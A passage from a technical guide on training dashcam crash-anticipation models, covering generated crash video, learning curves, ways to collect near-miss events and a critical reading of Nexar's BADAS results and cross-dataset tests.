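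In *Learning from the Unseen*, Guan, Liao and colleagues (2026) combine exponential frame weights with a penalty based on the highest-scoring frame in the first part of the clip. They reason that one frame should be enough to reveal a coming accident. On a positive clip, a single high score anywhere in that part keeps the penalty low, so the penalty may encourage very early alarms.

### How much Nexar gained

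Goldshmidt and colleagues tested augmentation and oversampling separately and together on Nexar's validation data:

| Positives | Augmentation | AP | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | No | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| Doubled | No | 0.924 | 0.922 |
| Once | Yes | 0.931 | 0.935 |
| Doubled | Yes | 0.939 | 0.941 |

Doubling the positives alone had almost no effect, though AUC fell slightly. Adding it to augmentation raised AP by 0.008, perhaps because augmentation made the repeated clips differ.

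These gaps could be due to chance. The paper gives neither the size of the validation set nor results from repeated runs. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.93 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.014 on a test set the size of the official Nexar one (672 positives and 672 negatives), and about ±0.037 with 100 of each. The margin on the difference between two models tested on the same clips is smaller, at about ±0.009 for the larger set and ±0.024 for the smaller if their AUCs have a correlation of 0.8.

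On the larger set, the full AUC gain of 0.014 and the gain of 0.019 from adding augmentation to doubled positives would therefore exceed chance variation. The differences from the other single steps would not, nor would any of the differences on the smaller set. Variation between random seeds adds uncertainty. Augmentation takes little enough effort to be worth using anyway, but a developer with 60 validation events can't expect to measure a benefit of this size or to choose the best three alterations out of ten.

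### From game engines to generated video

Altering a clip can't change who hits whom, so a developer who wants different collisions has to make new events. In a game engine or simulator, a program moves 3D models of vehicles along chosen paths and renders the result. The developer knows every position and the exact moment of impact, so nobody has to label the clips by hand.

In *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), Gosselin, Luo and colleagues cite earlier work on simulated crashes, including CarSim, a 2001 system that turned written accident descriptions into 3D simulations, and *Crash To Not Crash*, a 2019 project that used a simulator to teach a model to identify dangerous vehicles. They object that simulators produce unrealistic images, that rendering is resource-intensive and that people have to build each scene. Simulated clips are still used, however. *SynCrash* (2026) describes a contest whose entrants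 train only on clips from the CARLA simulator and are tested on footage from real roadside cameras.

*Video diffusion* replaces the graphics engine with a network trained on real video. During training, a program compresses a clip into a block of numbers z and mixes it with random noise ε to give √b × z + √(1 − b) × ε. At b = 0.25, z is multiplied by 0.5 and ε by 0.87. The network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new clip, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time, guided by a written description, a first frame or boxes that mark where the vehicles should be.

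General video generators were bad at crashes in 2025, though newer ones may do better. When Gosselin and colleagues prompted Nvidia's Cosmos for a head-on collision, the rear of one car rose into the air before impact. OpenAI's Sora produced a car that changed shape as it spun. The researchers attributed these failures to how few crashes most driving datasets contain. Later systems either trained on crash videos or planned the movement separately and used the generator only to render it.

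### Guan and colleagues' pipeline

Guan and colleagues took the second approach. They generated both crashes and ordinary driving, in six steps:

1. *Scene statistics.* A vision-language model, Qwen-VL, labels conditions such as weather and lighting in the existing videos. The program then picks conditions for new scenes in the same proportions.
2. *Maps.* Ordinary scenes use maps of randomly chosen places on US roads. Crashes use a few prepared layouts, mainly junctions and straight roads, because a US survey found that over 70% of crashes happen there.
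3. *Background traffic.* Vehicles enter at random times and take the quickest route to a random destination. A driving model called UniAD adjusts their movement when they interact.
4. *Crash paths.* A language model, Qwen3-Max, receives a description of the accident type, possible start and end points, and the road network as text. It writes several sets of paths that must cross, and marks the time of the accident. The crash must also fall within 30 degrees of the centre of the ego-vehicle's view.
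5. *Manual rejection.* People inspect the results and discard those with clearly unreasonable behaviour.
6. *Rendering.* A diffusion model draws each frame from the map, the vehicle positions, the chosen weather and the previous frame. The program simulates six seconds and drops half a second at each end, which leaves five-second clips like DAD's.

The manual check matters because two cars can pass the same point at different times without crashing. The paper doesn't report how many samples people rejected, so it's hard to estimate how much work the check takes.

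In the rendered clips, lane lines visibly shift between frames, and vehicles and buildings change shape. The renderer was trained on nuScenes, one of several driving datasets that Goldshmidt and colleagues describe as almost entirely safe, routine driving, so it learned from few real impacts. This matters less for anticipating a crash than for recognising one that has already happened.

The ego-vehicle in step 4 is an additional vehicle that films the accident, so the generated crashes seem to be mostly between other vehicles. This suits DAD, where 92% of the accidents are of that kind. For a driver-warning model, a developer would have to change the instructions to put the ego-vehicle on one of the crossing paths.

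Guan and colleagues compared four training sets for their own anticipation model:

| Training set | AP | Mean warning time |
|---|---|---|
| DAD | 85.8% | 4.11 s |
| DAD plus 40% generated clips | 90.1% | 3.71 s |
| DAD plus 40% real clips | 90.9% | 4.02 s |
| DAD with 40% replaced by generated clips | 83.8% | 3.40 s |

Adding generated clips raised AP by 4.3 points, nearly as much as adding real ones, but using them in place of real clips lowered it by 2.0. The DAD test set has about 165 positives, so by a rough calculation an AP near 90% has a margin of about ±5 points. The 0.8-point difference between adding real and adding generated clips is too small to rank them.

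The gain itself has more support, because six other models also improved when trained with the generated clips, by between 3.3 and 20.4 points of AP. However, some of the starting figures seem to come from earlier papers. UString's 53.7%, for example, is the AP that Bao and colleagues published. Part of the improvement may therefore come from other differences in how Guan and colleagues trained the older models.

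The shorter warning time may be an improvement. Accidents in DAD start 4.5 seconds into the clip on average, so a mean warning time of 4.11 seconds puts the typical first alarm about 0.4 seconds after the clip begins. Guan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, where a model can react to familiar scenery. On their own collection of 6,000 clips, the same model's warning time was 63% of the available time, compared with 91% on DAD.

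Some of the benefit may not come from the crashes. In an earlier version, *World Model-Based End-to-End Scene Generation for Accident Anticipation in Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liao and colleagues, 2025), the same group generated only ordinary driving, because they thought the visual signs of an accident were not yet well enough understood. They reported that the extra clips still improved their model. Testing generated crashes and generated ordinary driving separately would show how much each contributes.

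### Paired clips and other generators

Fang and colleagues made crash and no-crash versions of the same scene. Their generator takes an ordinary driving clip and a sentence such as "The ego-car hits a pedestrian", and replaces 22 frames (about 0.7 seconds) near the end. A second sentence describing safe driving produces the matching negative. Both versions have the same street, weather and camera, and both contain generated frames, so a model can't use the scenery or the artificial look to tell which one shows the crash.

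Training used 1,800 such pairs. A special loss pushed the features of the crash version away from those of the original clip and pulled those of the no-crash version closer. On DADA-2000, Fang and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.580, only a little above chance, and 0.523 without this loss. Cog-TAA, a model trained on real crashes, had an AUC of 0.833, though it also used written descriptions and records of where drivers looked.

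AP was misleading in the same test. The model trained on clips from another generator, Tune-A-Video, had the highest AP (0.752, against 0.744 for Cog-TAA) but an AUC of only 0.532. Fang and colleagues also report APs of 0.953 on the A3D dataset and 0.989 on the CCD dataset, but they tested only on crash videos there, so these figures don't measure false alarms on ordinary drives.

Both AP and AUC fell when adding generated clips took the training set past 3,000 samples. Fang and colleagues suspect that the clips became too similar, since each one keeps the style of the ordinary clip it came from. The generated clips came from 230 videos in one collection and 1,232 in another.

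Fang and colleagues present the method as needing no accident labels, but only the last stage works without them. They had already trained their generator on 7,419 accident clips from MM-AU, with human-written descriptions and marked start and end times. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Causal-Entity Reflected Egocentric Traffic Accident Video Synthesis* that DADA-2000 is a subset of MM-AU. Unless Fang and colleagues removed the DADA-2000 test videos first, the generator may have learned from them, which makes the low AUC harder to excuse.

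*Ctrl-Crash* gives the developer more control. It generates video from one real frame, guided by boxes that mark the vehicles' positions and by one of five crash types, including "none", so the same frame can produce a collision or a safe drive. Gosselin and colleagues tested only realism. When 40 students from their lab ranked videos of five crash scenarios, they clearly preferred *Ctrl-Crash* to two older generators for both physical plausibility and picture quality. This is weak evidence of its value in training, because a realistic clip may not improve a model.

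The no-crash versions also scored worse than the crash versions on an automatic measure of realism (0.45 against 0.30 to 0.39, where lower is better). Some of that gap is expected, because the real comparison videos showed crashes. But if part of it comes from lower image quality, a model trained on these pairs could learn to classify worse-looking clips as safe.

*AccidentSim* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines simulation with real backgrounds. A language model extracts speeds, directions and collision points from US crash reports, and CARLA calculates how the vehicles move after impact. Another language model, trained on these simulations, predicts the movement from new descriptions. The program then draws the vehicles over scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset.

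Zhang and colleagues judged the videos only for realism, but they used the vehicle paths and scenarios as training data. Adding the paths to real ones lowered a motion-prediction model's miss rate on real driving from 11.6% to 10.2%. Training on the scenarios cut a simulated car's collision rate from 55% to 7%. Neither test involved a model that anticipates crashes from video. The system's main strength is the movement after impact, which is of little use to a model that must raise its alarm before impact.

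### Whether generated crashes are worth using

Goldshmidt and colleagues argue that practical collision prediction requires training on real traffic "rather than synthetic or controlled environments", and that synthetic datasets can't replicate the rare events drivers meet. In their later *BADAS-3.0*, they trained entirely on recorded driving and used simulated scenes only for testing.

But their 2025 experiments don't test the claim. They show that a model trained on real collisions beats older models and that more real videos help, but no version was trained on simulated or generated crashes. Nexar also has a commercial interest in real footage. The best version in Nexar's ablation was trained with artificial rain and snow.

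In both studies that tested generated crashes as training data for anticipation, real clips worked at least as well as generated ones. Guan and colleagues found a gain when they added generated clips to a full set of real ones, but their dataset consisted mainly of other people's crashes. No result here shows that generated crashes improve a driver-warning model trained on a few hundred real near-misses. A developer in that position could reasonably try them after pretraining and ordinary augmentation, but these results don't justify collecting fewer real events.

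### Events that the small set lacks

A generator that copies the proportions of a small dataset also copies its gaps. In the 100-Car study, 6 of 761 near-misses involved pedestrians. Generating 1,000 more events in the same proportions would add about eight with pedestrians and none with cyclists. Guan and colleagues note that DAD has no snowfall, so clips matched to DAD will have none either. They defend matching when the test set stays the same, but say wider use requires adding the missing conditions. Up to 30% of crashes occur in places that are mostly missing from their prepared crash layouts.

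The developer can instead request the missing events from a generator trained on a larger collection. The generator may be able to produce them, but it is limited by its own training data. For example, Gosselin and colleagues trained *Ctrl-Crash* on crash videos from which they had removed scenes with visible people, to avoid producing violent content. *Ctrl-Crash* is therefore a poor source of pedestrian crashes.

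Even with a suitable generator, researchers still need a few dozen real events of the type being generated for testing. If their dataset has no near-misses with cyclists, for example, they have nothing to compare the generated ones with and can't tell whether training on them worked.

### Checking for rendering shortcuts

Generated clips introduce a new version of the picture-quality shortcut in CCD. Suppose a developer has 150 real near-misses and 300 real clips of ordinary driving, and adds 60 generated crashes. Every generated clip is positive, so the model can classify all 60 correctly by their unstable lane lines. If the developer also adds 120 generated clips of ordinary driving, a third of the generated clips are positive, the same proportion as among the real ones, and the artificial look no longer predicts the label. Generating only ordinary driving also creates a shortcut, because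 the model can classify every generated clip as safe without learning anything about traffic.

Even when the classes are balanced, a model can learn to associate the generator's texture with danger if the generator renders crashes worse than quiet roads. Developers can test for this more directly by passing real clips of ordinary driving through the generator's compression and decompression steps without changing their content. The copies show the same traffic with some of the generator's texture. If the model scores the copies clearly higher than the originals, it has learned to treat that texture as a sign of danger.

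Activation maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, can also reveal a problem. Fang and colleagues trained the same network on clips from five generators and compared the maps. With one generator, the network responded mainly to the sky, and with two others, to the background. With their own generator, it responded to the vehicles about to crash. A sensible-looking map doesn't show that a model works, because the maps cover only selected examples and the network trained on those clips still had an AUC of 0.580.

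The final comparison should test the models only on real events. The developer trains one model on the real clips with ordinary augmentation and another on the same clips plus the generated ones, using the same number of training steps and the same five seeds for both. Training a third model with the generated crashes but without the generated ordinary driving shows whether the balance between the classes matters. If the second model doesn't beat the first by more than the variation between seeds, the clips aren't worth generating.

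## Collecting more events and finding them in unlabelled footage

Real near-misses take longer to collect than generated ones, so a developer should estimate how much a few hundred more real ones would improve the model before collecting them. A *learning curve* gives that estimate. The developer trains the same model on increasing fractions of the labelled clips, tests each version on the same held-out events and extends the trend to larger datasets.

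### Fitting a learning curve

Suppose a developer has 240 near-misses for training and another 100 for validation. The developer trains on 30, 60, 120 and then all 240, keeping the proportion of negatives the same and leaving out whole recordings, not windows. The smaller sizes need several random draws, because a particular 30 near-misses may include no pedestrians. At a fixed false-positive rate, the averages might be:

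| Near-misses in training | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of validation near-misses missed | 40% | 34% | 29% | 25% |

The developer wants to miss no more than 20%. One way to extend the trend is to assume that each doubling of the data removes the same number of percentage points. Another is to use a power law, error = a + b × n^(−c), where n is the number of near-misses and c sets how quickly the error falls. The floor, a, is the error that remains however much data is added, for example because some events give no visible warning. Each curve in this table passes through the first and last results.

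| Curve | Fit at 60 and 120 near-misses | Near-misses needed to miss 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Same gain from each doubling | 35%, 30% | 480 |
| Power law, no floor | 34%, 29% | 640 |
| Power law, floor of 10% | 34%, 29% | 810 |
| Power law, floor of 15% | 33%, 29% | 1,160 |

All four curves fit the middle two results to within about one percentage point, but the number of extra near-misses needed to reach the target ranges from 240 to 920, depending on the curve. A curve with a minimum miss rate of 20%, which would make the target unreachable, fits almost as well. These results aren't precise enough to identify the right curve, since a miss rate of 25% measured on 100 events has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points.

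In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) found the same problem across a broad class of computer vision tasks. A power law can fit the results so far and still give a poor estimate of the data needed to reach a target. Their estimates improved significantly when they added a tuned correction factor and collected the data over several rounds. In this example, the developer could collect 240 more near-misses, fit the curve again and decide whether to continue.

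Most of the time is usually spent waiting for events to happen. If the 200-car fleet from the earlier estimate records 400 near-misses a year, collecting 240 takes about seven months and collecting 920 takes more than two years. If a reviewer checks 50 triggers an hour and one in nine is a real event, as with SHRP 2's hard-braking trigger, finding 240 events takes about 44 hours.

A flat curve means more clips of the same kind will probably not help, and the developer should check the labels and negatives before collecting more. A falling curve applies only to the current mix of events. If none of the 240 near-misses involve cyclists, the curve can't be used to predict how much adding 50 cyclist near-misses would help.

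### Nexar's curve from 1,500 to 40,000 videos

The best published curve of performance against dataset size for collision anticipation comes from Nexar. In their 2025 paper, Goldshmidt and colleagues trained the same design on sets of 1,500 to 40,000 videos, and AP on their validation set rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of videos. On the Nexar test, AP was 0.86 for the smallest set and 0.91 for the largest. The largest set is about 4.7 doublings of the smallest, so each doubling added roughly 0.01 AP.

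Each further gain of the same size therefore takes twice as many new videos as the one before. Going from 1,500 videos to 3,000 takes 1,500 new ones, but the same gain from 40,000 takes another 40,000, half of them collisions or near-misses. At an assumed $2 per labelled video, adding 1,500 costs $3,000 and adding 40,000 costs $80,000.

The logarithmic trend also has to slow down eventually, because AP can't exceed 1. If the gap between AP and 1 follows a power law instead, it shrinks by about 9% each time the number of videos doubles, and going from 40,000 to 80,000 videos raises AP by 0.008.

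The curve starts at 750 positives, so it is only a rough guide for a developer with 300 clips. Gains could be larger below that point. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because the 1,500 public videos cover a narrow range of collisions and the private collection may be more varied.

### Ways to collect more events

| Method | Main cost | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| More vehicles | Cameras, data transfer, months of waiting | The fleet's own drivers, routes and cities |
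| Looser triggers | Many more false triggers to review | Events without any jolt are still missing |
| Web video | Searching, permissions, relabelling | Spectacular crashes, with few near-misses or matching negatives |
| Pooled archives | Licences, removing duplicates, relabelling | A mixture of definitions and cameras |
| Search by place, weather or object | An index of the whole archive | Only conditions that somebody thought to search for |
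| A model that ranks recordings | A usable first model, then human review | Events like those the model already recognises |

*More vehicles* give the most representative footage, but even a huge fleet's footage can underrepresent some places. To protect privacy, Moura and colleagues excluded videos that began or ended within 100 metres or two minutes of the start or end of a ride. Their public dataset therefore probably contains few events on drivers' own streets or in the car parks where they stop.

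For a very large fleet, finding the events is harder than filming them. Nexar (2026) says in a press release that its 350,000 cameras record 100 million miles a month. At the rates in SHRP 2 and the 100-Car study, the fleet would record between 8,600 and 42,000 crashes and near-misses each month. It would take between 17 days and three months to record as many events as the 24,100 positives in the company's entire labelled set.

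*Looser triggers* are worth trying when a fleet is small, but the number of real conflicts a reviewer finds per hour falls quickly. At SHRP 2's confirmation rates, a reviewer who checks 50 clips an hour would find 11 real conflicts of any severity per hour from hard-braking triggers, but only one from sideways-acceleration triggers.

*Web video* is cheap to collect, but it can disappear. Moura and colleagues note that the YouTube videos behind A3D, a set of 1,500 accident clips, are no longer available at their original addresses. A3D also takes its normal driving from a separate dataset, according to a comparison by Zhou, which allows models to take the same shortcut as in CCD. In CTA, another web collection, about 12% of the clips come from monitoring cameras instead of dashcams.

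*Pooling archives* is the quickest way for a small team to get thousands of positives. Together, DAD, DADA-2000, DoTA and the public Nexar set contain about 8,000. If the proportions that Goldshmidt and colleagues found in the test sets hold for the full datasets, about 4,600 of these involve the ego-vehicle, six times as many as in the Nexar set alone. Around 3,850 of the 4,600 would need new event times to match Nexar's definition. At one minute per clip, relabelling them would take each annotator 64 hours.

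*Searching by condition* requires descriptions of the footage. Nexar's Atlas index covers scene content, weather, road type, time of day and detected objects. Goldshmidt and colleagues used it to find animal crossings, junctions at night, overtaking, rain, snow and fog. Developers who search this way should also collect ordinary driving in the same conditions, or the model can learn to treat fog itself as a sign of danger.

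### Ranking recordings with a trained model

A trained model can reduce the number of recordings that people have to watch. Suppose an archive holds 100,000 triggered recordings, of which 2,000 are crashes or near-misses. The developer sets a threshold at which the model flags 90% of the events and 5% of the rest.

| | Events | Other recordings | Total | Hours at 50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
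| Whole archive | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 | 134 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 | 1,866 |

Reviewing only the flagged recordings finds 90% of the events in 7% of the time it would take to review them all. Training on the 4,900 false alarms also targets the current model's errors, because they are *hard negatives*, examples of ordinary driving that the model wrongly flags as dangerous.

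Bai and colleagues based a training method on this idea. A first model discards the obvious negatives, using a threshold low enough to keep most positives. A second model then trains on all the positives and only the negatives that the first wrongly kept. They tested the method only in simulation. For a road model, some of the obvious negatives should stay in the second model's training set. Otherwise, it won't learn to recognise a quiet road and will depend on the first model to filter out that footage.

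In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt and colleagues ran BADAS-1.0, their model trained on 40,000 videos, over millions of unlabelled drives. They sent every clip that scored above a risk threshold to professional annotators, who confirmed or rejected it before it could be used for training. The team kept confident false alarms as hard negatives and also added clips found through Atlas.

### What changed between BADAS-1.0 and BADAS-2.0

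The new training set had 4.5 times as many labelled videos, but only a fifth more positives.

| | BADAS-Open | BADAS-1.0 | BADAS-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled videos | 1,500 | 40,000 | 178,500 |
| Positives | 750 | 20,000 | 24,100 |
| Negatives | 750 | 20,000 | 119,500 |
| Hard braking | None listed | None listed | 34,900 |
| Training windows | 15,000 | 400,000 | About 2 million |

BADAS-Open is Nexar's open model. If the new set includes all of the old one, Nexar labelled about 34 more videos for every positive it gained. In its press release, Nexar describes the training data as "two million real collision-risk events". That figure matches the number of windows, but there are about 80 times as many windows as positives, and they include ordinary driving.

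BADAS-2.0 did better on every measure in this table. The ten-group test is the 888-clip set of less common events mentioned earlier.

| | BADAS-1.0 | BADAS-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nexar test, mean AP | 0.925 | 0.940 |
| Nexar test, false-positive rate | 10.9% | 4.6% |
| Ten-group test, AP | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Ten-group test, events warned of in advance | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Animal events warned of in advance | 66.1% | 78.9% |
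| False-positive rate in the animal group | 7.4% | 3.7% |

Its average warning time for detected events on the ten-group test was slightly shorter, at 1.31 seconds compared with 1.43. If each missed event is counted as zero, the two models' averages are almost equal, at 1.20 and 1.22 seconds.

In *BADAS-3.0*, Goldshmidt and colleagues also scored both models by sliding a window along each Nexar clip. Mean AP was lower for both, at 0.861 and 0.876, but the gain was again 0.015, so it didn't depend on which scoring method they used.

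It is unclear how much of this came from the data, because the model and its training also changed. BADAS-2.0 has the same kind of encoder, with 300 million weights, but it averages the encoder's features instead of using an attentive probe. It also predicts the features one second ahead and uses them in its score. Training sampled two negatives for every positive and added label smoothing, which replaces labels of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values.

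Going by Nexar's earlier curve, the increase in positives (about a quarter of a doubling) would add roughly 0.003 to AP, and the increase in all labelled videos (2.2 doublings) would add roughly 0.023. If the earlier rate still holds, the actual gain of 0.015 is too large for the extra positives alone to explain. Better-chosen clips, more negatives or the new design could account for the rest.

Hard negatives should reduce false alarms, and on the 672 negative clips in the Nexar test, false alarms fell from about 73 with BADAS-1.0 to about 31 with BADAS-2.0. However, the two smaller models that learned from BADAS-2.0 had false-positive rates of 9.7% and 12.2%, close to BADAS-1.0's 10.9%, even though one of them had the same mean AP as BADAS-2.0. Part of the fall may therefore reflect where each model's scores lie relative to the threshold.

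Training the new design on the old 40,000 videos and the old design on the new 178,500 would separate the effect of the design from that of the data. Goldshmidt and colleagues report neither run. They conclude that the gains came from closing gaps in the data, not from a new loss function or a larger encoder, but this leaves the other design changes untested. A small team has the resources to train all four combinations of data and design, and should do so whenever it changes both at once.

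### Results for ten kinds of event

The ten-group test shows where BADAS-2.0 improved. Goldshmidt and colleagues don't give the number of positives in each group, so the counts here are inferred from their published percentages.

| Group | Positives | BADAS-1.0 warned in advance | BADAS-2.0 warned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 109 | 72 | 86 |
| Pedestrian | 79 | 75 | 74 |
| Junction | 54 | 51 | 52 |
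| Rain | 37 | 35 | 35 |
| Infrastructure | 32 | 22 | 29 |
| Overtaking | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Cyclist | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Motorcyclist | 25 | 23 | 24 |
| Snow | 25 | 23 | 25 |
| Fog | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| All | 435 | 372 | 397 |

Animals and infrastructure account for 21 of the 25 additional warnings. The gain on animals is probably not chance, because a net gain of 14 events would be statistically significant unless the two models disagreed on about half of the 109 animal events, which is unlikely for models this similar. Animals remain the hardest group, and Goldshmidt and colleagues point out that some enter the road too late for any camera to give a useful warning.

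For most other groups, it is impossible to tell whether new data helped, because the groups were too small or BADAS-1.0 already did too well on them. BADAS-1.0 warned of all 14 fog events, so BADAS-2.0 could not improve on it, and a perfect score on 14 events is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 19%. Goldshmidt and colleagues say the weather groups benefited directly from the clips found through Atlas, but advance warnings across the three groups rose only from 72 to 74.

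They also name overtaking and infrastructure as the two largest sources of missed detections and false alarms before the new data. But judged by its early warnings, BADAS-1.0 missed only one overtaking event, compared with 37 involving animals.

The test clips run for three seconds after the event, which makes some of the scores look better than they are for a warning system. BADAS-2.0 has a perfect F1 of 1.00 on infrastructure, yet it warned in advance of only 29 of the 32 events, so it must have detected the other three at or after the event. The AP of 0.994, which Nexar's press release headlines as 99.4%, has the same weakness, because a clip can rank highly when the model reacts only to the impact. The share of events warned of in advance is a better guide for a driver.

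Goldshmidt and colleagues also used BADAS-1.0 to help find clips for this test. Annotators may never have seen the events that it scored very low, which would inflate both models' scores. If some of the negatives were clips that BADAS-1.0 had confidently mistaken for events, the test would also be harder for it than for its successor.

### Why the AUC on DoTA rose from 0.72 to 0.99

The largest apparent improvement is on DoTA, where *Beyond the Beep* lists an AUC of 0.72 for BADAS-1.0 and 0.991 for BADAS-2.0. The first figure comes from the 2025 paper, and the scoring seems to have changed since. *BADAS-3.0* gives new APs for the older models, whose weights should be the same as before:

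| Test set | BADAS-Open, 2025 | BADAS-Open, rescored | BADAS-1.0, 2025 | BADAS-1.0, rescored | BADAS-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoTA | 0.94 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| DADA-2000 | 0.87 | 0.991 | 0.90 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| DAD | 0.66 | 0.893 | 0.94 | 0.885 | 0.922 |

Under the new scoring, BADAS-1.0 scores almost exactly the same as BADAS-2.0 on DoTA, so the extra data can't explain the jump. The rescored table doesn't include AUC, but three other models with an AP of 0.998 on DoTA have AUCs of 0.983 to 0.985, which suggests that BADAS-1.0's AUC would also be about 0.98.

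One possible explanation is that the newer method slides a window along the whole clip and takes the highest score. The negative clips from DoTA and DADA-2000 last only four seconds, so longer positive clips would give the model more chances to produce a high score, and some of their windows might show the crash.

The rescored figures also weaken the case for collecting more data. BADAS-Open was trained on 1,500 videos and BADAS-1.0 on 40,000, yet their scores differ by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. DoTA and DADA-2000 may now be too easy to reveal a difference between the models, and DAD has only 13 positives. Still, the benefit of the 38,500 extra videos is clear only on Nexar's own tests.

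### Finding the events that a model misses

A model can't flag an event it scores as safe. Suppose that 1,900 of the 2,000 events in the earlier archive involve vehicles and 100 involve animals, and that the model flags 92% of the vehicle events and 50% of the animal events. The reviewers then see 1,748 vehicle events and 50 animal events. Animal events make up 5% of the real events but only 2.8% of the new training clips, and a model trained on those clips may be no better at finding them in the next round.

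Goldshmidt and colleagues observed this kind of gap in BADAS-Open. Its recall was noticeably lower for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than for vehicles, and much lower still for animals, which don't appear in its training positives. The gap also can't be detected from the search results alone, because a model's measured recall is 100% if every known event is one that it flagged.

*Random audits* estimate how many events the search missed. A reviewer watches 1,000 of the 93,300 recordings that the model didn't flag, which takes 20 hours, and on average finds two events. Finding two gives a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.7% for the rate of missed events, or roughly 50 to 680 in the archive, so the search found between 73% and 97% of all events. This estimate is imprecise, but the audit would still show if the search had missed half the events.

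*Searches that don't use the model* find more events per hour. The developer might take every recording from a few dozen junctions with many reported crashes, or every recording in which an object detector finds an animal, and have people review them all. If the reviewers find 60 events and the model had flagged 51 of them, its recall on those recordings is 85%, with an interval of 74% to 92%. The estimate applies only to those junctions or to animals. Nexar used Atlas for this kind of search, which may be why the animal group improved even though BADAS-1.0 was weak on it.

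*Disagreement between models* is a third source of candidates. The developer runs two models and reviews the recordings that one scores high and the other low. Two copies of the same network trained with different random seeds work poorly for this, because they are trained on the same labels and tend to miss the same kinds of event. It is better to compare the video model with a system that was not trained on those labels, such as a rule that raises an alarm when any detected object gets too close, or a vision-language model asked whether an animal is on the road.

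Events from the random audits are especially useful for testing because the model didn't choose them. A developer can add them to the test set with a random sample of the flagged events, weighting each clip by the number of recordings it represents. In the example, each audited clip represents about 93 recordings, so one missed event found in the audit counts as much as about 93 events from a group that was reviewed in full.

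## Testing on other roads, cameras and rarer kinds of event

Even a test set that includes random audits covers only the fleet, cameras and cities that supplied it. Its held-out clips share lenses, streets and annotators with the training clips, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the model will work with a different camera or in a different country. A difference between the training data and the conditions where the model is used is called a *domain shift*. It can affect how the video looks, how people behave on the road, or what the labels mean.

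| Shift | Example | Typical effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Another lens, heavier compression, snow | Scores change although the danger is the same | Unlabelled local video, augmentation, a new threshold |
| Behaviour | Driving on the left, dense scooter traffic, more pedestrians | Normal manoeuvres look dangerous, or dangerous ones look normal | New labelled events and new negatives |
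| Label meaning | Near-misses are positives in one dataset and negatives in another | The measured score changes although the model's output is the same | Relabelling |

A change in what the labels mean can look like a failure of the model. Suppose a test set has 100 crashes, 100 near-misses and 800 clips of ordinary driving, and a model ranks all 200 events above the ordinary clips but orders the crashes and near-misses randomly. If near-misses count as positives, the model's AP is 1.00. If they count as negatives, the same ranking has an AP of about 0.50 and an AUC of 0.94.

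Changes in appearance are the easiest to isolate. If a developer mounts two kinds of camera in the same cars, both film the same traffic, so any difference between the model's two scores comes from the camera. The comparison doesn't require footage of crashes, and ten cars driving for 20 hours each provide 360,000 pairs of two-second windows. Changes in traffic behaviour are harder to isolate, because a new city changes the scenery as well as the traffic.

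### Training on DAD or CCD and testing on the other

In *A Dynamic Spatial-temporal Attention Network for Early Anticipation of Traffic Accidents*, Karim and colleagues (2021) trained DSTA on DAD and tested it on CCD, then did the reverse. They also trained it on DAD combined with an equally sized random subset of CCD.

| Trained on | Tested on | AP | AP from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | DAD | 72.3% | 35.4% |
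| CCD | DAD | 35.7% | 35.4% |
| DAD and part of CCD | DAD | 69.7% | 35.4% |
| CCD | CCD | 99.6% | 33.3% |
| DAD | CCD | 36.0% | 33.3% |
| DAD and part of CCD | CCD | 98.9% | 33.3% |

Both cross-tests gave almost the same AP as guessing. A new threshold couldn't have helped, because the model hardly ranked crashes above ordinary driving at all. Its average warning times were 4.98 and 4.99 seconds, which suggests that it raised the alarm at the start of nearly every clip. (DAD's crashes begin 4.5 seconds into the clip, so the paper may have measured to the end of the clip instead.)

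The experiment does rule out dataset size as the reason for the high scores on CCD. The model still had an AP of 98.5% on CCD when trained on only a subset of CCD the same size as DAD.

The cross-dataset test can't show what caused the failures. A model trained on CCD may have learned the picture-quality shortcut, which is useless on DAD, but that doesn't explain why a model trained on DAD fails on CCD. Part of the reason could be that the ego-vehicle is involved in 53% of CCD's accidents but only about 10% of DAD's.

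How the video was prepared may also have affected the cross-test results. DSTA takes in features computed from each frame and its detected objects, not the frames themselves. Karim and colleagues got these features from the teams that published the datasets, who had used different object detectors. Unless Karim and colleagues recomputed the features for the cross-tests, the detector changed along with the dataset.

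Training on both datasets restored most of the performance, but the model was then tested only on sources it had trained on. To find out whether mixing sources also helps on a new source, a developer with three datasets can train on two and test on the third, holding out each dataset in turn.

### From CAP to DADA-2000 and Nexar

A newer model, from *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, did much better on unfamiliar video. The researchers trained it on CAP and tested it on DADA-2000 and Nexar without further training. The table gives recall averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 10% and over three points in time before the crash. Guessing would score about 0.05.

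| Trained on | Tested on | Average recall | Mean warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DADA-2000 (1,771 videos) | DADA-2000 | 0.440 | 1.07 s |
| CAP (8,959 videos) | DADA-2000 | 0.464 | 1.16 s |
| CAP | Nexar | 0.361 | 1.02 s |
| CAP, then Nexar | Nexar | 0.510 | 1.29 s |

On DADA-2000, the model trained on CAP did slightly better than the one trained on DADA-2000 itself. The researchers credit CAP's size and diversity, but CAP has five times as many videos and also covers more kinds of scene, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Training on a random 1,771 CAP videos would show how much of the gain comes from size. The gain is also small relative to the uncertainty of a 198-video test, where a recall of 44% has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points.

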